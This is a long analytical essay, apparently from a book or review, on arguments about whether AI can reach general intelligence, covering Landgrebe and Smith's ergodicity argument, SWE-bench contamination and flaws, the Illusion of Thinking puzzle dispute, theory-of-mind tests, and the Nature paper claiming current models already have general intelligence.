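The 2026 paper relies on the idea of *ergodicity*. In an ergodic process, following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith's example is an idealised bottle of water at rest, in which each molecule is eventually equally likely to be anywhere.

They take an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. There are two ways to calculate the growth per round:

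average across many players = (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05

typical growth for one player = √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

The average wealth of a large group grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round, because one win and one loss turn $100 into $90. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, but half the players have about 50 cents or less. Roughly 86% have lost money, and a few enormous winners account for the high average. The average is therefore a poor guide to what is likely to happen to any one player.

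Landgrebe and Smith see a similar danger in machine learning. Developers adjust a model to reduce its average error on a set of examples:

training error = (sum of the errors on *n* examples)/*n*

They use this average to estimate how often the model will go wrong later. The estimate is reliable only if the later cases come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up with the same probabilities. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings constantly produce new situations, so the distribution keeps changing. A model with excellent results in training and testing may therefore still do badly later. People can respond well to new situations without preparation, and Landgrebe and Smith call this ability intelligence.

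The gamble shows a gap in this argument, because it is non-ergodic and yet two lines of arithmetic describe it very well. A player could also learn the odds by watching earlier rounds, since the rule never changes. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, which they think lack such regular patterns. If so, the obstacle is the lack of stable patterns, and they must show separately that human life has too few for a machine to learn.

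The lack of a guarantee does not mean that a model will fail. People also learn from a limited past and then face a changed world, with no guarantee that they will cope. To set machines apart, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why brains can handle the change and no trained model can.

Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that machine learning cannot produce AGI. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) examines one such proof, by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, and finds that it depends on allowing the training data to follow an arbitrary distribution. Human behaviour has patterns that may make it much easier to learn than arbitrary data.

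### Whether a machine needs a model of the mind

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that nobody has the right mathematics now. They compare their result with the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. That proof derives a contradiction from assuming that such a program exists, but they offer nothing comparable. They say that success would require a discovery even more far-reaching than calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having thought it impossible. Rapaport replies that early hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

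Rapaport also doubts that a machine needs a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. People do not drive that reliably, so Rapaport thinks it would be enough for the cars to have fewer serious accidents than people do.

Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, makes a similar point about hurricanes. People understand hurricanes imperfectly, and imperfect computer models are among their best tools for coping with them. If such models are enough for people to cope, they could be enough for a machine. If not, people do not really cope either, and it is unfair to demand more of a machine.

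Simon's best objection is that copying one particular thing is different from making another thing of the same kind. Meteorologists may never predict exactly where a hurricane now at sea will make landfall, but they can simulate a realistic hurricane. Similarly, engineers may never copy a particular person's mind, but AGI requires only a system with human-level intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is therefore much stronger against "uploading" a person to a computer than against AGI.

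Some evidence supports this view. An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) notes that researchers had mapped all 302 neurons of a roundworm and still could not model its behaviour. This is a good reason to expect brain simulation to be hard, though language models do not depend on simulating a brain.

### How Landgrebe and Smith explain high scores

Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why AI systems keep doing better on tests of reasoning and expert knowledge. They argue that the tests are unreliable, and their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real issues in public software. For each problem, the model receives a description of the issue and the existing code, and it passes if its changes satisfy a set of hidden tests.

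OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit published that February. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required unnecessary details. For one problem, a solution could fail unless it included a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't ask for.

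The company also found contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some problems or their original solutions. Gemini reproduced details of one solution when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that a high score on such a test is weak evidence of general ability. But while memorised solutions inflate a model's score, most of the flawed tests rejected correct work, which lowers it. The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 often failed, and the flawed problems in the audit make up about 16% of the full benchmark.

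They also contrast scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it was released, though they acknowledge that Pro's problems are harder. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

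The new score is therefore hard to interpret too. If every broken task were impossible, no model could score much above 70%. A model that reached 80.3% must have passed some of the broken tasks, perhaps because the tests accepted incomplete work, or because the model guessed the unstated requirements or had seen the answers.

Landgrebe and Smith see these problems as examples of *Goodhart's law*, often summarised as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". They report that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best result. This can raise a company's score even if all the versions are equally good, because scores vary by chance.

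They write that bad benchmarks weaken the evidence that AI has general intelligence but do not show that general intelligence is impossible for a machine.

### Whether the same reply works for new proofs

None of these criticisms works well against AI proofs of previously open problems, since the answers could not have been in the training data. A proof checker verifies every step, so people mainly need to check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Developers may choose famous problems for publicity, but this does not make a proof less valid. Companies are more likely to announce successes than failures, however, so the proofs show what AI can do at its best and not how often it succeeds.

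Landgrebe and Smith could give a better reply. They distinguish complex systems from *logic systems*, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. Mathematics has fixed rules, so they could say that it was always a field where machines might do well. They have never denied that AI can be very useful for restricted tasks.

This reply saves Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion but weakens their premise that engineers need a model of the system that produces human intelligence. They regard the brains mathematicians use to find proofs as complex systems, yet AI found new proofs without any adequate model of a mathematician's brain. They now have to explain why other kinds of thinking would require such a model when finding proofs did not.

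New proofs also count against one of their predictions. They expect machines not to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material", and expect tests with constantly renewed questions to show this. A new proof is itself such a sequence, so the prediction is false if taken literally. They may mean sequences very different from anything in the training data, but they would then need to say beforehand how different.

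Landgrebe and Smith's earlier predictions about conversation have also become harder to defend. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that no machine could master human dialogue in its full generality. They described this as going "one step further" than Searle, because they denied that a machine could even behave like a human speaker. They argued that conversation varies too much for anyone to collect enough training data, and that much of what people mean is not in their words.

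In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with another person and an AI system at the same time, then decide which was human. When they told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it as the human 73% of the time. The result should reduce confidence in the reasons Landgrebe and Smith gave for their 2019 claim, since a shortage of data did not prevent a machine from holding a convincing short conversation. It does not refute the claim itself, because five minutes is short and full human dialogue also includes gestures, tone of voice and interruptions. Landgrebe and Smith had also said in advance that Turing's original test was not a useful criterion for AGI.

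### Why the choice of argument matters

Suppose someone is 90% confident in Searle's argument, and a model then does well for several years on tests that are constantly updated with unfamiliar problems. This result is no less likely if the argument is sound, so the person can reasonably remain 90% confident.

Someone who is 90% confident in Landgrebe and Smith's argument cannot do the same. Suppose they think the result has a 5% chance if the argument is right and a 50% chance if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.1, so their confidence should fall from 90% to about 47%. If the model fails instead, their confidence should rise only to about 94%, because a failure would not be surprising even if AGI were possible.

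This protection also means that believers in Searle's argument cannot cite a model's mistakes as support, or use the argument to predict what AI will be unable to do. A program that understands nothing, in Searle's sense, could still replace a lawyer or break into a bank's computers, so the argument offers no reassurance about what AI might do. Landgrebe and Smith's book, subtitled *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, does offer reassurance, but only because it claims that machines will fail at certain things.

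Some sceptics cite Landgrebe and Smith when a model fails and Searle when it succeeds. The two arguments are consistent, but a success that Landgrebe and Smith's argument made unlikely should still lower a sceptic's confidence in that argument. The sceptic can admit that the forecast was wrong and still think that the machine understands nothing. Sceptics should also decide before a test whether its tasks count as restricted. If they call a task restricted only after a machine has mastered it, Landgrebe and Smith's argument no longer predicts what machines will fail to do.

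## Judging people and machines by the same standard

Someone who multiplies 47 by 86 in their head and gets it wrong probably lost track of a digit and would get it right with a pencil. When a language model makes the same mistake, many people conclude that it can't do arithmetic at all. They may be right, but the mistake alone does not justify judging the two cases differently.

### Competence and performance

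The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the terms *competence* and *performance* in 1965 to separate speakers' knowledge of their language from their use of it. English grammar lets a speaker put one clause inside another, so "the mouse the cat the dog chased caught squeaked" is a grammatical sentence. Most people can't follow it on a first reading, which Chomsky's followers attribute to limited memory rather than ignorance of English grammar.

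Psychologists now use the distinction between competence and performance for abilities of all kinds, and in 2020 Chaz Firestone applied it to comparisons between people and machines. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. These definitions can apply to a machine whether or not it has knowledge.

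Test performance does not always match ability. A student who copies the answers can pass an exam without having the ability it tests, and an anxious expert can fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf observe that psychologists keep both possibilities in mind when they study people, but that researchers who study language models readily suspect that a model with a good score lacks the ability and seldom suspect that a model with a poor score has it.

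One reason is that we usually know more about a person than a single result. The expert who failed may have explained the same subject well the week before. We also know from experience how nerves and tiredness affect people, but not what disrupts a language model. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers are also motivated by a reasonable wish to resist exaggerated claims about AI.

Some linguists use the distinction to set language models aside altogether, arguing that the models learn patterns of usage and not the knowledge behind them. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, thinks this may be premature, because models can learn the nested structure of sentences even from about as much text as a child might encounter.

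People can also abuse the distinction between competence and performance. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that many cognitive scientists doubt the distinction is so sharp even in people. A theorist who can blame any failure on circumstances can never be proved wrong, so they should have separate evidence for that explanation, such as a success under better conditions.

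### Biases for and against machines

*Anthropomorphism* means crediting a system with human traits on too little evidence. For example, a user might conclude that a chatbot feels guilty because it wrote that it feels terrible about a mistake. A model trained on millions of human apologies would probably write that whether or not it felt anything.

*Anthropocentric bias* is the opposite error. It means denying that a system has an ability because the system doesn't show it the way people do, or holding the system to a standard people would fail. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish two kinds.

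They call the first *auxiliary oversight*, the assumption that a failure always means the ability is missing. In one study they discuss, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses, like the one about the mouse. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

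The way researchers pose a question can have a similar effect. They can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or they can check which one the model assigns a higher probability. The second method often reveals grammatical knowledge that the first misses. A model may also need more computation to reach the right answer. One experimental model had to work out what was too big when someone needed larger jars for their glow sticks. Its leading answer was "jars" after a few internal steps and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

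A good explanation for a model's failure is often hard to tell from an excuse. One group of researchers found that language models matched or beat people at letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did much worse, which they took as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The first group replied that the new version required counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which models did badly unless they could run code. This reply is reasonable because researchers can test it by letting the models run code, but it would be much weaker without other evidence that models were bad at counting.

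Millière and Rathkopf call the second kind *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a machine lacks an ability because it uses a different method from people. In their view, a network that has learned an unfamiliar method of adding can still add if the method works for all numbers. A program that looks up sums in an enormous table can't really add, because it fails on any sum missing from the table. Some people think the method matters for reasons other than how widely it works, and the dispute over whether behaviour is enough for intelligence is largely about whether they are right.

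The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term *anthropofabulation* for defining an ability in human terms while exaggerating how well people exercise it. For example, a critic who says that a model can't reason because an irrelevant detail misled it is assuming that such details never mislead human reasoners. Yet the irrelevant details in the story of the feminist bank teller mislead many people.

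### When it is fair to excuse people more readily

A good argument for treating human and machine failures differently is that we have evidence of people's abilities from outside the test. Millière and Buckner give the example of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. We have independent reasons to credit people with it, because it appears early in childhood, applies specifically to other agents and can vary separately from general intelligence. Millière and Buckner suggest that claims about language models may need similar supporting evidence.

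Suppose that people and models with a certain ability fail a test 10% of the time, and those without it fail 90% of the time. If we were 99% sure that an adult had the ability, then by Bayes' rule a failure would leave us about 92% sure. If we were 50% sure that a model had it, the same failure would leave us only 10% sure. We would excuse the person and not the model because we started with different beliefs about them, even though we treated the failure as equally strong evidence in both cases.

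This argument justifies different starting assumptions about people and machines, but not testing them under different conditions. The assumptions about machines should change as other evidence about them comes in.

A pass is often weaker evidence of an ability in a machine than in a person, because the machine may have met similar tests in training. But a model's differences from people also give it more ways to fail despite having the ability. Suppose a model without the ability would pass 60% of the time because it had seen similar tests, and a model with the ability would fail 30% of the time because of the format. If we were initially 50% confident that a model had the ability, a pass would raise our confidence to only 54%, and a failure would lower it to 43%. Both results are weak evidence, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss the passes but treat the failures as showing that the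 ability is missing.

### How well people do on the tests

To say that a machine is below or above the human level, one needs to know how people score. Many benchmarks have an official answer for each question but no human results, so readers may assume that people would get everything right.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, checked how often people agree with the official answers in nine benchmarks of common sense and social understanding. They collected 2,685 responses from 117 people to 30 questions from each benchmark. On average, people agreed 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 88% on simple ethical questions, 73% on recognising irony and 72% on judging whether an action was morally permissible. On recognising supportive language it was 45%, which is worse than guessing.

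One statement in that last benchmark was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official answer is "unsupportive," but participants gave the statement an average rating of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

A model that scored 80% on questions like these would have agreed with the official answers more often than the participants did, but a reader who imagined people scoring 100% would think it clearly worse than people. Calling it superhuman would be just as misleading. A model that matched 95% of the official answers about supportive language would have to disagree with the average participant on at least half of those questions. It would be very good at predicting what the benchmark's makers had decided, which is not obviously the same as being good at recognising support.

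Ying and colleagues distinguish *human-level* from *human-like* performance. A human-level system gets as many answers right as people do. A human-like system also shows similar uncertainty and makes similar mistakes, which would be useful for simulating public opinion but a drawback for proving theorems.

The figure of 69.7% does not apply to all tests. Ying and colleagues chose subjective tasks, where people have good reason to disagree, and their participants rated each option on a sliding scale instead of picking one. On a mathematics problem, a person who disagrees with a correct answer is wrong. It still matters which people a study uses for comparison. Most members of the public would do very badly on Humanity's Last Exam, while the specialists who wrote it could at least answer their own questions. The same model could easily count as superhuman when compared with the public but subhuman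 when compared with the specialists.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a paper that many critics took as proof that AI models don't really reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. These included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The researchers used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

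- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** The player swaps *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space. This takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
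- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Ordinary language models did at least as well as reasoning models on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but the accuracy of reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

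As the puzzles approached the size at which models failed, the models wrote less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure did not help much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet it typically went wrong by the fourth move of River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

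The paper includes no results from people on these puzzles, so nobody can say how far below people the models were. Someone who had to write out 255 moves without touching any disks might well make a mistake, and few observers would conclude that they could not reason. But a careful person with paper and plenty of time might finish without an error.

### The objections and the replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, argued that the failures came mainly from the design of the experiment. A list of moves for 13 disks would not fit within some models' output limits. In another person's replication, a model described the pattern and wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, yet the original paper counted models as failing these puzzles.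 The scoring for Blocks World accepted any valid solution, but the instructions asked for the shortest one, which is much harder to find.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials to draw a firm conclusion.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because accuracy had collapsed well before the puzzles became impossible or too long for the models to write out. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before a model could run out of space. Models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which has a solution.

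Lawsen accepts that accuracy fell before models reached their limits and suggests that they chose to stop early. Stopping early could explain an incomplete list but not an illegal move. The suggestion is also a risky reading of what the model wrote, because a person who breaks off "to avoid making this too long" usually knows how to go on, while a model could have learned the phrase from people without being able to finish the list.

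Shojaee and colleagues compare models that write programs to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand. They also point out that solutions to these puzzles were probably in the training data, which is a fair objection because a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise. But the original test does not measure the ability to discover a solution very well either. Once a player knows the procedure, the Tower of Hanoi mostly tests whether they can carry it out many times without a mistake.

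Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection about length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to struggle at about eight disks, so the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation. They also gave the model only solvable versions of River Crossing. It succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people, which makes the puzzle easy at any size, but it still did badly with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

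### How small errors can look like a collapse

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer another explanation for the sudden drop. They suggest that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text build up as a task gets longer, and that the model makes a mistake once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has one parameter for the rate of these inaccuracies, *r*, and another for roughly how many ways the model can plausibly go wrong. When the second parameter is 2, the formula reduces to

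accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so three more disks could take a model from near-perfect accuracy to almost none, even though it was using the same method throughout.

The full formula closely matched most of the results from about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, though it failed completely in one case. The explanation also fits a check by Shojaee and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words, since inaccuracies of this kind can build up without that randomness. But the formula is meant for long, repetitive tasks and does not explain why a model would break the rules of River Crossing by its fourth move. The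 River Crossing failures are therefore better evidence of a weakness in reasoning than the more famous failures with the disks.

Later models have had similar trouble. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and the Rubik's Cube. Accuracy again fell abruptly beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%. Utsho and colleagues argue that a system that really reasoned would get worse gradually, but this claim is undermined by a formula they use themselves, the one behind LeCun's argument that errors build up. At 99% reliability per move, the chance of a perfect Tower of Hanoi solution is 73% with five disks, 8% with eight and almost zero with ten. Accuracy would therefore also fall abruptly for a system that followed the right procedure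 but occasionally slipped.

Models can produce longer solutions with help from the system around them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split the work into small steps and completed more than a million of them without a mistake, about as many as 20 disks require. Whether this counts as the model's own ability is partly a matter of definition, as it is with a person who needs a pencil. But it does mean that engineers could fix unreliability over long tasks without waiting for a new kind of model.

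Judging by the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, the leading models of late 2026 are far better at unfamiliar puzzles than the models Utsho and colleagues tested. They can probably also solve larger versions of these puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 scores do not show how much larger, because working out the rules of a new game is a different skill from making thousands of moves without a mistake.

### The theory-of-mind tests

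An earlier dispute followed a similar course. In a classic test of theory of mind, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". A child who understands false beliefs will say the person expects chocolate. In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3 did about as well on such tests as nine-year-old children. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories, such as making the bag transparent so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person expected chocolate.

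Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review the studies that followed. Kosinski had an assistant write forty new tasks that could not have been in the training data, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Another group wrote a new set of tests, and GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people. In 2025, a third group looked at the errors on Ullman's stories and found that many came from not inferring that people can see into a transparent bag. When the researchers stated this explicitly, many of the errors disappeared.

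Those errors may therefore have had little to do with reasoning about beliefs. If a model wrongly treats the popcorn as hidden from view, it follows that the person expects chocolate. But working out what someone can see is a large part of working out what they believe, so the hint may have supplied some of the reasoning the model needed to do. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also several generations old, and their mistakes are poor evidence about current models.

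Ullman also argued that even full success on altered stories would not be enough to credit a model with theory of mind, because it might have succeeded without the reasoning people use. Someone who holds this view would need evidence about how the model produces its answers, not just a harder test.

### Whether one failure can settle the question

In both disputes, people argued over a yes-or-no question, either whether the models could reason or whether they had a theory of mind. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that such questions are often badly posed. One of his examples is two academic publishers' guidance to authors, which states that AI tools "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats human thinking as something a system must either have in full or be dismissed as lacking entirely. He would rather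 ask which tasks a system can do, how reliably and under what conditions.

If reasoning is something a system either has or lacks, and no real reasoner would make a certain mistake, then a model that makes that mistake even once can't reason. But if reasoning comes in degrees, failing a puzzle with eight disks is evidence of where the model's limit lies, and its success with five disks still counts. We already describe people's skills in degrees. If someone can multiply two-digit numbers in their head but not four-digit ones, we say their mental arithmetic is limited rather than saying they can't multiply.

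The same argument applies to successes, since each of a model's abilities needs separate evidence. Lin also warns against taking fluent writing as evidence that a model has beliefs or desires, so his argument supports neither the view that every chatbot has a mind nor the view that chatbots are only autocomplete.

Some abilities, however, are closer to all or nothing. The rule for the Tower of Hanoi is the same for any number of disks, so someone who has learned it with three disks should be able to apply it to four. If a player solves the puzzle with three disks but keeps making illegal moves with four, even with the disks in front of them and as much time as they like, they have probably memorised a solution without learning the rule. The same conclusion would be fair for a model that failed under equally generous conditions.

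## Whether behaviour is enough to show intelligence

People cannot observe each other's intelligence directly. They infer it from how others talk and solve problems, because that behaviour is hard to explain in any other way. Philosophers call this *inference to the best explanation*: accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than any rival. In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that the same inference shows that language models already have general intelligence.

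### The argument in Nature

The four were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. They use "general intelligence" to mean being good at many things, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify because it is superhuman only at arithmetic.

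Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers, according to an article by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, enough to pass a Turing test. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues think leading models have already reached the first two tiers. In their view, general intelligence does not require the third tier, perfection, mastery of every subject or a mind built like a human one.

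Their argument can be set out in four premises:

1. People credit each other with general intelligence because it best explains what they say and do.
2. It is fair to judge machines by the same kind of evidence, without demanding anything that an intelligent person can lack.
3. Current language models show the range and depth of ability that leads people to credit each other with general intelligence.
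4. Nothing explains the models' behaviour better than general intelligence does.

If all four premises are true, we should conclude that the models have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues mostly defend the second and third, but every inference to the best explanation depends on something like the fourth.

They answer several objections by describing someone who is intelligent but lacks the supposedly essential feature. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so intelligence doesn't depend on movement. People have false memories and cognitive biases, so intelligence doesn't require freedom from error. The Oracle of Delphi, imagined as something that gives accurate answers but only when asked, would be intelligent without having goals of its own. A chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good as one who needed a single year, so slow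 learning doesn't rule out intelligence.

Some of these examples are weaker than others. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Will Conner points out that Hawking had a body and pursued goals of his own. People who think intelligence needs a body often mean that it needs feedback from its surroundings, which Hawking received all his life. Another commenter, Daniel Story, notes that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost every cognitive task a human can. Some of those tasks involve controlling a body, so it is odd to call it biased to include them.

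Chen and colleagues also discuss the objection that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding and so must fail on truly new problems. The best evidence against this prediction is that models have solved new mathematical problems. One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) adds that it is hard to say what would count as only filling in gaps between training examples. A model's inputs can vary in so many ways that, on a common mathematical definition, nearly every response to a new input goes beyond the examples. But solving new problems doesn't show that a model understands them, so the objection about understanding remains.

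Belkin suggests that people resist the conclusion because it threatens their belief that humans are uniquely intelligent. Turing described a similar reaction in 1950, the "heads in the sand" objection, which people make because thinking machines would be frightening. Some critics may well have this motive, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

### Whether a known mechanism makes intelligence unnecessary

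In a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (April 2026), Alfredo Vannacci of the University of Florence denies that general intelligence is the best explanation of what language models do. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, so when we credit a person with intelligence, we have no competing explanation. Engineers designed language models, however, and know that they work by "statistical optimization of token prediction". Vannacci thinks this explains the models' behaviour and that intelligence adds nothing to the explanation.

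*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) expresses much the same view, with the example of typing "Mao Zedong was..." into a chatbot. On this account, the user is only asking which words are most likely to come next, though they may feel that they are asking for an opinion.

If neuroscientists one day explained everything people say and do in terms of neurons, their explanation would be sufficient without mentioning intelligence. By Vannacci's principle, we would then no longer have grounds to call people intelligent, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept.

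Vannacci could reply that people would still count as intelligent because the concept of intelligence comes from them, as his letter says. This is reasonable, but it changes the argument. The important difference between people and models would then be that people are the original example, and it would no longer matter whose mechanism we understand. The reply also doesn't cover other animals. Bumblebees can learn to roll a ball to a target for sugar by watching another bee do it, and they will roll the nearest ball even if the other bee used one further away. Many people would take this as a sign of some intelligence, and would probably still do so if someone mapped every connection in the bee's brain.

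In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro imagines finding one of today's language models on an alien probe, with no record of how anyone built it. He expects many people would think it more likely to be intelligent than the same model built by humans, although the two would behave identically. He accepts that a system's history is evidence about it, but disputes how much that history should count once people have studied the system's behaviour and internal workings.

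Learning how something works sometimes shows that it isn't what it seemed. Once a conjuror reveals the hidden compartment, nobody still thinks the coin vanished. But when chemists worked out how stomachs break down food, they did not show that stomachs don't really digest. Vannacci's argument works only if token prediction is like the hidden compartment. A reader who thinks reasoning is a kind of computation will see it as more like the chemistry, because a full description of the model's computations might simply be a description of how it reasons. A reader who thinks intelligence involves more than computation will side with Vannacci. His letter treats the issue as a question about what we know of two systems, but the answer depends on what the reader believes intelligence is.

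Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle. To establish it, he would want evidence that a system's behaviour "cannot be fully accounted for by its known generative mechanism alone". Taken literally, this requirement rules out every program, however intelligent, because everything a program does results from its mechanism. He may mean only that the behaviour must go beyond what statistical patterns in text could explain. Researchers can investigate that, but only by looking inside the models.

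### What "token prediction" explains

Suppose someone asks a model to multiply 47 by 86 and it correctly answers 4,042. The model got there by predicting tokens, but the same would be true if it had answered 4,142. Token prediction explains why the model produces text at all and how its developers trained it, but not why it gave this answer rather than another. Grzankowski (2024) similarly argues in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that prediction alone leaves straightforward questions about a model's outputs unanswered.

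To explain a particular answer, researchers have to find out what the network computed. Gilestro describes a small network that had learned to add as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers found that it turned the numbers into waves and combined them using rules from trigonometry, a method that works for any pair of numbers on the clock. A network that had instead memorised a table of sums could have had the same training and given many of the same answers. So we can't tell which kind of network developers got just from knowing that they trained it to predict the next token.

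In another experiment, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, but they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. Tracking the board was apparently a good way to predict the next move.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (*A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, 2025) compare the training objective of language models with evolution. People would be "just next-child producers" by the reasoning that critics apply to these models, since natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants. Yet evolution produced complicated creatures, so a simple objective can have a complicated result. Hussain and colleagues also note that most developers no longer train models only to predict text. Developers later reward answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, although prediction still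 took up most of the data and computing power in 2025.

Millière and Buckner call the underlying mistake the "Redescription Fallacy". It is the same mistake as arguing that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, when that is how a piano produces harmony.

These arguments show that Vannacci's explanation is incomplete, but not that the models are intelligent. The best-understood examples come from small networks with narrow tasks, and researchers still disagree about the methods used to read a network's internal activity. Gilestro acknowledges that even if a model tracks an Othello board, it may do so only because this helps with prediction. The two sides disagree about whether that falls short of understanding.

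### Whether the inference works for a system trained on human text

Chen and colleagues also face a problem, because we usually know a lot about a person before we judge their intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued on Daily Nous that an inference to the best explanation has to use all the available information, including what produced the behaviour. Most people in a grocery store can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. But if they learned that a large team had spent years making imitation fruit and some of it was on the shelves, a glance would no longer be enough.

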